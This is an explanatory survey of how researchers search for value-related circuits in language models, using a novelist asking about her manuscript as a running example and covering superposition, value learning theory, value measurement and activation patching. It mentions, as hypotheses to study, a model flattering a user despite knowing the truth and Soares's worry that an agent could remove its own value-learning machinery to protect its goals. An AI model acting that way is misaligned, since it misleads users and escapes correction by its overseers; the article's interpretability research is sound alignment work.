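# Searching for value learning circuits in neural networks: what has been found and what a convincing search requires

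## What a value learning circuit would be

A value learning circuit would be a set of connected parts inside a neural network that acquires human values, or that applies them when the network chooses what to say or do. A value here is a lasting priority, such as honesty or security, that guides choices across many situations. The term "value learning" comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It refers to the problem of how a machine could acquire human values from data, feedback or observed behaviour, since nobody can write them in by hand. The term "circuit" comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. So far, researchers have mostly found single neurons, directions and layers that shift the values a language model expresses. They would be making a larger claim if they said they had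 found a circuit.

In the example used here, a woman has spent four years writing a novel. She pastes the chapters into a conversation with a language model, which she treats as a friend, and asks whether the book is ready for publishers. It isn't ready, and the model's reply can begin with "Not", as in "Not yet", or with "Yes".

### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. Each token position then carries a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the result after the last layer *L* as a plain sum:

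$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP blocks have added along the way. (The formula leaves out a normalising step, which for any one input comes close to simple rescaling.)

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from each position it can draw on, gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the residual stream. Without attention, the words "four years" in the middle of the message could not affect the end of it, where the reply begins. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time. Each block expands the position's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron,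 and projects the result back down. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in these blocks.

At the final position the model compares $h_L$ with a stored output vector $u$ for every token in its vocabulary. The score of "Not" minus the score of "Yes" is therefore

$$(u_{\text{Not}} - u_{\text{Yes}})\cdot h_L$$

Researchers score the values a model expresses by differences of this kind, usually taken over whole replies. Because $h_L$ is a sum, the difference splits into one number for each component. In an invented example, the difference is +1.5, with a late attention head contributing +2.3, one MLP block −1.1, and everything else +0.3. The head may only be copying forward a result that other parts computed ten layers earlier, so its large contribution doesn't show that it holds the model's honesty. An early component with a direct contribution of zero may be the one that all the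 later ones depend on.

### Directions, features and superposition

The vectors inside a network have thousands of entries, and single entries seldom mean much, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations along which some property varies. Suppose the residual stream at the end of the novelist's message lies further along a direction $\phi$ the more the truth would hurt her. Then the product $\phi\cdot h$ measures how strongly the network represents that hurt, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the activations should change the reply. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, which covers only some concepts, and substantial counterexamples to the strong version, which covers all of them.

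A feature is a property that the network represents, usually recovered as a direction that is active on few inputs. Researchers disagree on a stricter definition, and this matters for values. Barez and colleagues require that a feature predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour connected with it. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. A direction that makes a model more honest could easily pass the first test but may well fail the second, since honesty plausibly contains at least a reluctance to assert falsehoods and a readiness to volunteer bad news, and a network might represent these separately.

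Networks also seem to store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Bereska and Gavves explain it with a toy model that squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector and then rebuilds it:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Their illustration puts five features into two dimensions as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours falsely read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. Because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, a bias *b* of about −0.31 removes the false readings and leaves only the active feature. But when the first and third features are active together, each reads only 0.19 and the inactive one between them reads 0.62, so only the inactive feature remains after the bias and ReLU.

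So the scheme works as long as features are rarely active together. A real model has far more dimensions and much less interference. Still, when values conflict, at least two of them bear on the choice at once, as honesty and kindness do in the novelist's case, and tidy readings are likely to be least reliable there. Superposition also explains why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Switching off a neuron because it is active on unwelcome truths may well switch off something else too.

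### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a part of a network that someone claims carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, made of two attention heads. The first head records at each position which token came before it. The second finds an earlier position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. If "Mara Voss" has appeared once, the two heads together raise the probability of "Voss" the next time "Mara" occurs, which neither could do alone.

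In a circuit for the novelist example, some MLP neurons in the middle layers might respond to flat dialogue and a sagging plot. Attention heads would move that assessment to the end of the message, along with the information that she is a friend who has put in four years. A later block would combine the two and make "Not" or "Yes" more likely. This is a guess, and nobody has shown that any model works this way, but an answer would have to identify the same kinds of things: the parts, the information that passes between them, and how that information determines the choice.

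Watching activations cannot establish such an account, because a component's activation may vary with honesty without contributing to it. Researchers therefore intervene on the model and observe how its output changes. They set a component's contribution to zero or to its average (ablation), replace its activation with one from another run (activation patching), or add a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way (steering). One successful intervention does not show that they have found everything relevant to the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that matter for refusal may remain unfound.

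Values pose a further difficulty because most circuit discovery methods, according to the same survey, explain how a model produces one specific token. Explaining how the model produced "Not" in this conversation explains only one choice. A model that values honesty would also have to be honest when a patient asks about a prognosis or a customer asks about a rival's product, and a circuit for honesty would have to account for those replies too.

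### Value learning as a problem

The term "value learning" is older than the language models in which people now look for it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, began from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can expect. He argued that this aim doesn't match human goals, so that very capable agents built on it would often work at cross-purposes to people. He proposed "value learners" instead. Such an agent starts without a known utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, and its designers specify only what counts as evidence about that function. In a simplified form, it rates an action *a* by

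$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid \text{evidence})\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

It averages over candidate utility functions *U*, weighting each by its probability given the evidence. If the novelist has said she would rather hear bad news now than later from twenty publishers, candidates that favour candour become more probable, which raises the score of "Not yet".

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses an earlier proposal to explain why programmers should not write the utility function by hand. The proposal was to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then build a system that brings about as much recognised happiness as possible. The best solution to that task is an enormous number of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. The goal contains no information about whether the smiling thing has moral worth, so a strong optimiser will sacrifice moral worth for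 a higher count. If the programmers forbid animatronics, the system will move to the nearest solution they forgot to forbid.

Learning values from labelled examples avoids having to write them out by hand, but the system may learn something else that fits the same examples. Soares retold a parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods but had learned to detect brightness, because all the tank photographs came from a cloudy day. Similarly, if every honest reply in the training data is also blunt, a network could learn bluntness instead of honesty, and a researcher who later finds the responsible parts may mislabel them.

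Soares also distinguished understanding what people intend from being built to pursue it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. So finding a feature that tracks honest and dishonest statements in a network doesn't prove that the network behaves honestly. A model could accurately represent what the novelist needs to hear and still answer "Yes".

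Some of this literature doesn't concern mechanisms. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* is only about defining the behaviour people would want from an AI system, and the definition may assume infinite computing power. Dewey and Soares instead imagined working agents with a built-in learner that updates their ratings of outcomes as they observe more. Soares worried that such an agent might remove its value learning machinery if it predicted that further learning would lower its rating of the outcomes it currently rates highest. An agent with a built-in learner would contain a value learning circuit almost by definition, but language models aren't made this way.

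### Four things the phrase could name

Developers train a language model by gradient descent. A training program runs the network on an example, measures the error with a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and moves all the weights θ a small step in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The number η sets the size of each step. If raters preferred "Not yet" in conversations like the novelist's, many such steps make "Not" more probable there. The program that takes these steps is outside the network. No attention head stores the raters' judgements, and no neuron computes the update. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network contains the product of that learning. A search inside the network therefore can't find a part that learned honesty in training.

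The most natural candidate for a value learning circuit is a value-applying circuit, the parts of the network that make honesty affect the model's choice between "Not" and "Yes". This circuit does no learning, and one trained model is enough to search for it. Most work described as finding values in networks is of this type.

A second possibility is the installed change, meaning the difference between the model's weights before and after the training that made it more honest. Studying it requires both versions of the model. The installed change is a difference between two networks rather than a circuit, though the training may have created a circuit or only altered how strongly an existing one acts. The change also may not correspond to anything a person would call a value. Developers commonly use preference training, which is further training on judgements of which responses are better.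 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this practice as aimed more at performance on specific skills than at calibration to specific values. Developers may also keep updating a model after release. The installed change then keeps growing, but the program that makes the updates is still outside the network.

The phrase could also mean a value-inferring circuit, which lets a network learn about someone's values while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the novelist wrote, twenty messages earlier, that she dropped her last writing group because everyone in it was too kind. The model can use that remark to answer her more frankly than it would answer a stranger. What it learned about her exists only in the activations for this conversation, and is lost when the conversation ends unless some outside memory keeps it. Gradient descent produced the ability to make such inferences,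 but the model makes them as it runs. This meaning comes closest to what Dewey described, but it still falls short of his value learner because a model can infer that she wants candour without acting on it. To be a value learner, the model must also pass the inference to the parts of the network that apply values.

Finally, some circuits predict reward. In reinforcement learning, "value" means the total reward an agent can expect from its present state onward, so a paper that reports "value neurons" may only have found neurons that predict reward. What a model values can differ from the reward it expects. If raters tend to like flattery, a circuit that predicts reward accurately will respond more strongly to the flattering answer "Yes, it's wonderful" than to the honest answer "Not yet". A researcher who mistook this circuit for the one that encodes the model's values would conclude that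 the model values flattery over honesty, even if the reverse is true.

### Many influences or one objective

People disagree about what there is to find even for value-applying circuits, the simplest of these targets. Filan (2023) asked the shard theorist Quintin Pope in an interview whether very capable AI will look like coherent optimisation of a single utility function or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

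Pope and Alex Turner hold the second view, which they call shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles. The smile triggers the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. Over time this builds a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is near. In shard theory, a person's values are a collection of such influences. Pope and Turner started from the human brain, but the overview *Shard Theory* extends the idea to reinforcement learning in general and aims to explain how the pattern of reinforcement shapes the values an agent learns.

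If that is right for language models, a search for honesty should turn up many partial mechanisms. The parts that produce "Not yet" for the novelist might do little when the model reports a mistake in its own code. Training history should predict which mechanisms exist. For example, if raters rewarded candour mainly in code review, candour should be strongest there. Developers who found one mechanism could monitor it, strengthen it, or check in which situations it fails to activate, but they could not determine the model's values from that mechanism alone.

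On the rival view, the network represents a single objective that its other parts use. Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, "Just Retarget the Search", relies on this view. He assumed that a capable AI has an internal concept corresponding to some good target, such as what the user intends, and that it plans with a general search process that could work equally well for different goals. Researchers would then identify both and rewire the search process to aim at the concept. If this view is right, they should find a compact representation of the goal, and changing it should change the model's behaviour in every context without reducing its skill. For example, a model whose goal was changed from honesty to comfort would skilfully flatter the novelist and reassure the dying patient.

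Setting the target directly would offer a much larger benefit than anything in shard theory, because it would remove the worry that training has left the system with a different goal from the one its developers wanted. Wentworth conceded that somebody would still have to pick the right target, and that he would not trust the scheme on its own with a superintelligence. He also guessed that "user intention" is easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than "human values".

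Commenters on the post challenged its assumption about search. One pointed out that no system can compare 10^100 plans with 10^15 operations. It might compare ten, but then most of the work is in generating those ten, and changing the target doesn't change how they are generated. Another noted that the chess program Stockfish speeds up its search with rules of thumb that are useful only for winning. Those rules and its endgame tables would not help it maximise its number of pawns instead. Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in a maze wherever the exit is. He added that people take on new tasks all the time, so they must have some search process that others can point at a new goal. But he granted that most people mostly "operate out of cache", relying on habits they have already formed.

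That concession allows for a mixture, in which many context-dependent influences share general planning machinery. The objections look strong for the novelist's question, because the model computes its first word in one pass through its layers. That leaves little room for weighing plans, so the answer seems more likely to come from stored habits. A search for a central objective would do better to study a model that works for hours towards a goal.

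A single finding will rarely show whether a model has one central objective or many separate shards. A direction that shifts honesty in every conversation may be a central objective, or it may be a shared concept that a hundred separate mechanisms use. Several small mechanisms may be shards, but they may also be parts of one larger mechanism that a crude method has split up. A more informative experiment changes the suspected part and then tests the model in situations that have little in common except the value. For honesty, these could be questions about a novel, a prognosis and a bug in the model's own code.

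## Turning a value into a measurable behaviour

To learn much from intervening on a network, researchers need a number that goes up when the behaviour is present. They mostly turn a value such as honesty into a number by comparing the probabilities of two replies, giving the model a questionnaire, making it choose between options in a dilemma, or having another model grade what it writes.

### The preference margin

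Take a prompt $x$, a reply $y^+$ that expresses the value and a reply $y^-$ that doesn't. The preference margin is

$$m(x) = \log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x)$$

For one-token replies this equals the score of "Not" minus the score of "Yes", because the constant that turns scores into probabilities cancels. A difference of +1.5 means that "Not" is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as probable as "Yes". For longer replies, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up:

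$$\log p(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The margin is useful for circuit work because it changes smoothly. If removing an attention head lowers it from 1.5 to 1.2, the researcher can see the effect even though the model would still usually answer "Not". But the margin only compares two replies that the researcher wrote. If a model gives one reply a probability of one in a billion and the other a probability of one in a trillion, the margin is large, 6.9, but the model will almost never produce either reply. The researcher therefore also has to let the model write freely and read the results.

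### Schwartz's values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Most questionnaire work on models uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, chose it for its empirical support and its coverage. It has ten values, which Schwartz defined as motivational goals found across cultures and arranged in a circle:

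| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure | shared with self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, control of people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
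| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking norms | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for custom and religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close by | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of everyone, and of nature | self-transcendence |

The values form a circle, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite values, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. Researchers can use this pattern to check their scores. An intervention that really raises benevolence should tend to raise universalism and lower power. If all ten scores go up together, the intervention has probably made the model more agreeable.

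The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person in each item and asks how similar the respondent is, on a six-point scale that starts at "Not like me at all". One item begins "It is important to her to be rich." Han and colleagues gave models both the 40-item and the 57-item version, using three prompt templates and averaging the results. Schwartz's usual scoring also subtracts the respondent's average over all items:

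$$s_v = \bar r_{v} - \bar r_{\text{all}}$$

A model that answers "like me" to everything then scores zero on every value.

Schwartz placed honesty under benevolence, with helpfulness and loyalty, rather than making it one of the ten values. The PVQ is therefore a poor measure for the novelist's case, because telling her the truth and being kind to her would both count towards the same score.

### Dilemmas and graded text

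Dilemmas put two values in conflict and make the model choose. Models often favour whichever option is labelled with a particular letter, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ask every question in both orders and average the results. They interpret a constant "A" as indifference, because averaging it to 50–50 makes the rest of the model's choices easier to fit. Averaging corrects the score, but the parts of the network that favour the letter A are still active on any single run, and a search that uses single runs may well find those parts.

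Free text comes closest to what users see. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o grade open answers from 0 to 10. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 1-to-5 scale and averaged ten gradings of each answer. Averaging reduces random error in the judge's scores but does not remove bias. The judge in that paper also rated how strongly a value was present in the text, so a reply that discusses honesty at length could score high even if it then flatters the novelist.

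### A matched pair for honesty

Suppose a researcher wants an honesty score from the novelist's conversation. She fixes two replies of equal length, "Not yet" and "Yes, now". She then adds a plain fact to the prompt, so that the result won't depend on the model's literary taste: six early readers agree that the ending fails. The partner prompt is identical except that the ending "works". An honest model should lean towards "Not yet" after the first prompt and "Yes, now" after the second. Her score is the difference between the two margins:

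$$D = m(\text{fails}) - m(\text{works})$$

In invented numbers, 1.5 − (−2.5) = 4.0. A model that flatters everybody gets a $D$ near zero, however strongly it leans towards "Yes".

So far, $D$ only shows that the model reports what it was told. Honesty matters when there is a reason to say something false, so both prompts should also mention the four years of work and the woman's hope for good news. If $D$ falls to near zero with these details added, the model is accurate only when it has no such reason to be inaccurate. The pair of prompts with these details is the one worth using for activation patching.

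Even then, a $D$ of 4.0 could have other causes, such as a difference in topic between the two prompts. If the partner prompt had been a request for a synonym, any component that responds to manuscripts would have looked like a component for honesty. Using the same manuscript in both prompts rules out that explanation.

Wording is harder to get rid of. "Fails" might make "Not" more likely simply because negative words tend to occur together. A control pair keeps the two words but makes them irrelevant to the question: the readers' verdict stays the same in both prompts, and it is the woman's printer that fails or works. If the printer pair gives a difference of 1.0, the researcher can subtract it:

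$$D_{\text{honesty}} = D - D_{\text{printer}} = 4.0 - 1.0 = 3.0$$

(This assumes that the two effects add up on the log scale, which is only roughly true.)

The model might also be matching the mood of the prompt, giving gloomy answers to gloomy messages. To test for this, the researcher writes one prompt in which the woman has just lost her job but the ending works, and another in which she has just got married but the ending fails. If the margin follows the mood, the original score largely measured sentiment.

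Length distorts the raw margin most. Each extra token usually lowers a reply's summed log-probability, so a forty-word honest reply will tend to score lower than a ten-word flattering one almost regardless of what the model values. Because $D$ uses the same two replies after both prompts, a fixed length penalty cancels. The effect of length doesn't cancel in graded text, where a longer answer has more room to mention the value. A control prompt for which a short and a long reply are equally honest shows how much of a score comes from length alone.

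Finally, many studies bring out a value by telling the model to hold it, so the resulting difference may measure how well the model follows instructions. Han and colleagues compared replies with and without such an instruction. The part of the mechanism specific to instructed replies made models more compliant in general, even in translation and in jailbreaking, where a user tries to get past a model's refusals. A control prompt with the same form but irrelevant content, such as "You value brevity", reveals this problem, and leaving out the instruction avoids it. The novelist shouldn't write "be honest with me" either, because that is also an instruction.

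### Knowing, stating and acting

Soares's distinction between understanding a goal and pursuing it also applies to tests of a model's values. Su and colleagues argue that yes/no and multiple-choice datasets mostly test whether a model understands a value. They instead used open questions about everyday situations and had GPT-4o remove judgemental or emotionally loaded phrasing that might reveal the expected answer.

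Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested whether recognising a value and applying it are separable inside a model. They gave six open-weight models three kinds of task and scored each by the probabilities of the answer options. For curiosity, a model judged whether an abstract description was about curiosity, judged whether a story showed it (children spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic), and chose between actions such as hunting for treasure and going home. Adding the value's direction to the activations shifted the story judgements and the choices, but not the judgements about abstract descriptions.

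This is encouraging for anyone who wants to find the parts that apply a value rather than the parts that define it. But the contrast may be weaker than it looks. They kept only stories where the model wasn't already close to certain. The abstract descriptions came from sentences written to be either strictly relevant or irrelevant to the value, and a model may have been too sure of those for steering to make a difference.

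What a model states can also differ from what it does. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny ranking one country's people above another's when asked outright, while its forced choices imply a ranking. They also asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. More than 60 percent of the time, the largest models named the option that their forced choices had ranked highest. The open answers are therefore related to the ranking, but it failed to predict many of them, and they show only what a model says it would do.

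A hiring task in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour. Without being asked about their values, models rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. When the models had to give a reason before rating, their preferences changed on several cultural dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation. A stronger test for the novelist's model would be to have it submit her manuscript, then check whether its letter to the publisher claims that the book is finished.

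### Do models have stable values?

Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that they do. They gave 23 models forced choices over 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

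where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model picks the better outcome about 76 percent of the time. The fit improved with model size. Cycles, where a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1 percent in the largest models, whereas coin-flip answers would produce them in a quarter of all triples. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings also survived translation, typing errors, rephrasing, new option labels and long stretches of unrelated software logs.

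These results rule out noise, but they don't show that the models hold the values, because a model that reported what most people would prefer could be just as coherent.

Khan and colleagues found much less stability. They put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the words. These changes often moved answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

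They also re-examined the most striking claim in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again ranked countries. When they added one, the model chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

Both results can be true. The ten-to-one figure comes from fitting curves of the form $U(N) = a\ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries' curves have the same slope, equal utility requires

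$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

With $a = 0.5$, a utility gap of 1.15 already gives a ratio of ten, so the exponential can turn a modest preference into a shockingly large ratio. A model might well have such a preference and still treat the lives as equal whenever that answer is allowed. The neutral option matters a great deal for a circuit search, because researchers who study only the forced choices could find whatever GPT-4o uses to break ties and present it as the source of the model's view on human worth.

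Work from 2026 has added evidence to both sides. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on Schwartz's ten value dimensions, alongside about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national population. That last comparison is weak because a country's spread comes from thousands of different people, while a model's comes from one system answering repeatedly. The evidence that models waver is also indirect, because it comes from predicting the emoji in tweets, a task with correct answers. The effect of the situation described in the prompt is more useful here. Descriptions of social norms significantly shifted scores on eight of the ten values. Scores for power, stimulation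 and hedonism moved easily, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly moved.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the stable-values view comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, in which Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered comparisons between countries in 37 percent of tests. Paraphrasing did so in 10 percent, and changing the sampling temperature did so in 5 percent, which is about what chance would produce at their significance threshold.

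They then repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes and five models. The overall order barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and no-context versions.

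So models seem to rank broad outcomes consistently, such as saving a life above receiving money, but their trade-offs within that ranking are much less stable. This also fits the earlier robustness checks, which used unrelated software logs that don't give the model a different task. The meaning of the shifts is less clear, because Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. A human ghostwriter would also write different things for Reddit and for a teacher without changing her values.

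### What a score must satisfy

A search for causes makes sense once the score changes with the fact that should matter and changes little across the control prompts. The effect also has to be large compared with the noise. If $D$ averages 4.0 but rewording the prompt moves it by 3, a patching experiment will mostly find components that respond to the rewording. The preference should hold when a neutral option is added, and the score should predict what the model writes or does when it isn't given two replies to choose from.

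Shard theory would lead one to expect a behaviour to depend on context. A researcher can still search for a circuit when it does, but the dependence limits what they can claim. Suppose $D$ is 4.0 for the novel, 3.6 for a patient's prognosis and 0.1 for a bug in the model's own code. The first two results justify a search for a circuit for candour about other people's bad news, but calling that circuit "honesty" would be a mistake.

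## Finding candidate components by contrast and intervention

Once a score such as $D$ proves reliable, a researcher can look for the parts of the network that produce it. Some methods only compare activations across prompts, which takes the least computation. Others change an activation and measure how the score changes, which usually takes more computation but gives better evidence that a component matters.

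### Probes and difference-in-means directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. She records the activation $a$ at one layer and token position for many prompts, labels each prompt by whether the model's reply was honest, and fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{honest}\mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. If the probe also predicts honesty on new prompts, that layer contains information that goes along with honest replies. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, when researchers used it to catalogue what networks represent, including syntactic categories and sentence length. They add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

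A difference-in-means direction needs no training at all:

$$v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{value expressed}) - \text{mean}(a \mid \text{value not expressed})$$

If activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) for honest replies and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the difference $v$ would be (2, 0). Few examples are enough to compute such a direction. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find one for refusal. They computed a direction at every layer and at each position after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best.

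Both methods find correlates. If the honest replies in the sample mostly deliver bad news, $v$ will represent bad news as well as honesty. Even a perfectly accurate probe may be detecting information that the network doesn't use. The word "fails" is in the novelist's prompt, so a probe can probably recover the readers' verdict from many layers, including layers that have no effect on the reply.

### Steering

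Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, tests whether that direction can affect behaviour:

$$a^* = a + \alpha v$$

A positive α should make the novelist's model more candid, and a negative α should make it more flattering. Cheng and colleagues add the direction at every token of the prompt and the reply.

The effect of steering can depend heavily on the strength α. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, tried to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse requests by steering all its attention heads. They succeeded 94 percent of the time at strength 1 but only 6 percent at strength 2. A refusal counted as a success only if a judge model also rated it fluent and relevant, so the stronger steering probably made the replies less fluent or relevant.

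A successful result still leaves open whether the model normally uses the direction. A researcher can push activations to places they never reach by themselves, and the reply may change for reasons that have nothing to do with ordinary honesty. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a more careful test. It concerns prompts that contradict what a model has memorised, in matched versions with a high-authority and a low-authority source. For a direction $s$ of length 1, the product $z = s\cdot h$ says how far an activation $h$ lies along it. The test gives the low-authority run the $z$ of its high-authority partner and leaves everything else in the activation alone:

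$$h'_{\text{low}} = h_{\text{low}} + (z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})\,s$$

The experimenters also made the reverse swap, and counted how often the model's choice of answer changed.

In the novelist's case, suppose $z$ along a candidate honesty direction is 4 when the readers say the ending fails and 1 when they say it works. The researcher would add the difference, 3, to $z$ in the second run. If the reply then moves towards "Not yet", the differences that occur naturally along this direction contribute to the choice.

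### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's whole activation instead of its position along one direction. The researcher again uses the matched pair from the honesty score. The prompt in which the ending fails is the "clean" one, and its partner is the "corrupted" one. (Nothing is wrong with the corrupted prompt, but that is the usual name.) In new invented numbers, the margin of "Not yet" over "Yes, now" is +3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. She then takes these steps:

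1. She runs the clean prompt and saves the activations.
2. She runs the corrupted prompt, but overwrites the output of one attention head with its saved output from the clean run.
3. She lets the later layers compute as usual and reads off the new margin.

Suppose the margin rises from −1 to +2. The head has recovered this share of the difference between the two prompts:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}} = \frac{2+1}{3+1} = 75\%$$

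She repeats the last two steps for every head she wants to test.

Even with a share of 75 percent, this head may not be where the model does its weighing. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the results of the earlier steps. Restoring the early head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. The novelist's head may likewise only pass on the results of earlier computation. The shares of different components can also add up to far more than 100 percent.

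Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the model needs the head. The researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts the head's activation from the corrupted run. If the margin falls only from 3 to 2.6, the head accounts for 10 percent of the difference by this test, although it restored 75 percent by the other. Both figures can be correct. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two simple arrangements in which components A and B feed a component C:

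- If C needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but breaking either one disrupts C.
- If either A or B is enough for C, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works.

The novelist's head looks like the second case, so the researcher should look for another head that carries the same information.

Patching finds only components that process the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching won't find components that represent "the answer is a country", because these are active in both runs. This is a serious problem when searching for values. The novelist's two prompts differ in what the readers said, so patching between them mainly finds the components that carry the readers' verdict to the reply.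 The components that make the model report the verdict instead of comforting the novelist may behave identically in both runs, in which case swapping their activations changes nothing.

To look for those parts, the researcher needs another pair of prompts. The ending could fail in both, with only one mentioning the four years of work and the woman's hope for good news. If these details lower the margin from 3 to 0.5, patching between the two prompts can show which components the pressure to flatter acts through.

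Some data come with ready-made pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for reward models, which are networks that score replies as human raters would. It uses the reply that raters preferred as the clean input and the reply they rejected as the corrupted one. This saves the work of constructing pairs, but the two replies usually differ in length, tone and content, and patching traces all of these differences together.

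The measure of success also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference in log-probability between two answers most, because the components' contributions to it roughly add up. Probability is less consistent, since raising a token's score by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that simply damages the model tends to bring all answers closer together, so a rise in the difference from −1 to 0 might only reflect damage. A rise to +2 is harder to explain that way, but the researcher should still check whether "Not yet" became more likely or "Yes, now" only became less likely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different measures and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different results. They recommend corrupting the prompt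 by swapping words, as the novelist's pair does.

### Ablation and path patching

Ablation, which sets a component's output to zero or to its average, needs only one prompt. The choice between zero and the average can change the result, since later layers may depend on the average. Ablation is also less specific than patching. Removing a head that helps the model parse English may lower the honesty score, but so would almost any other damage to the model's reading.

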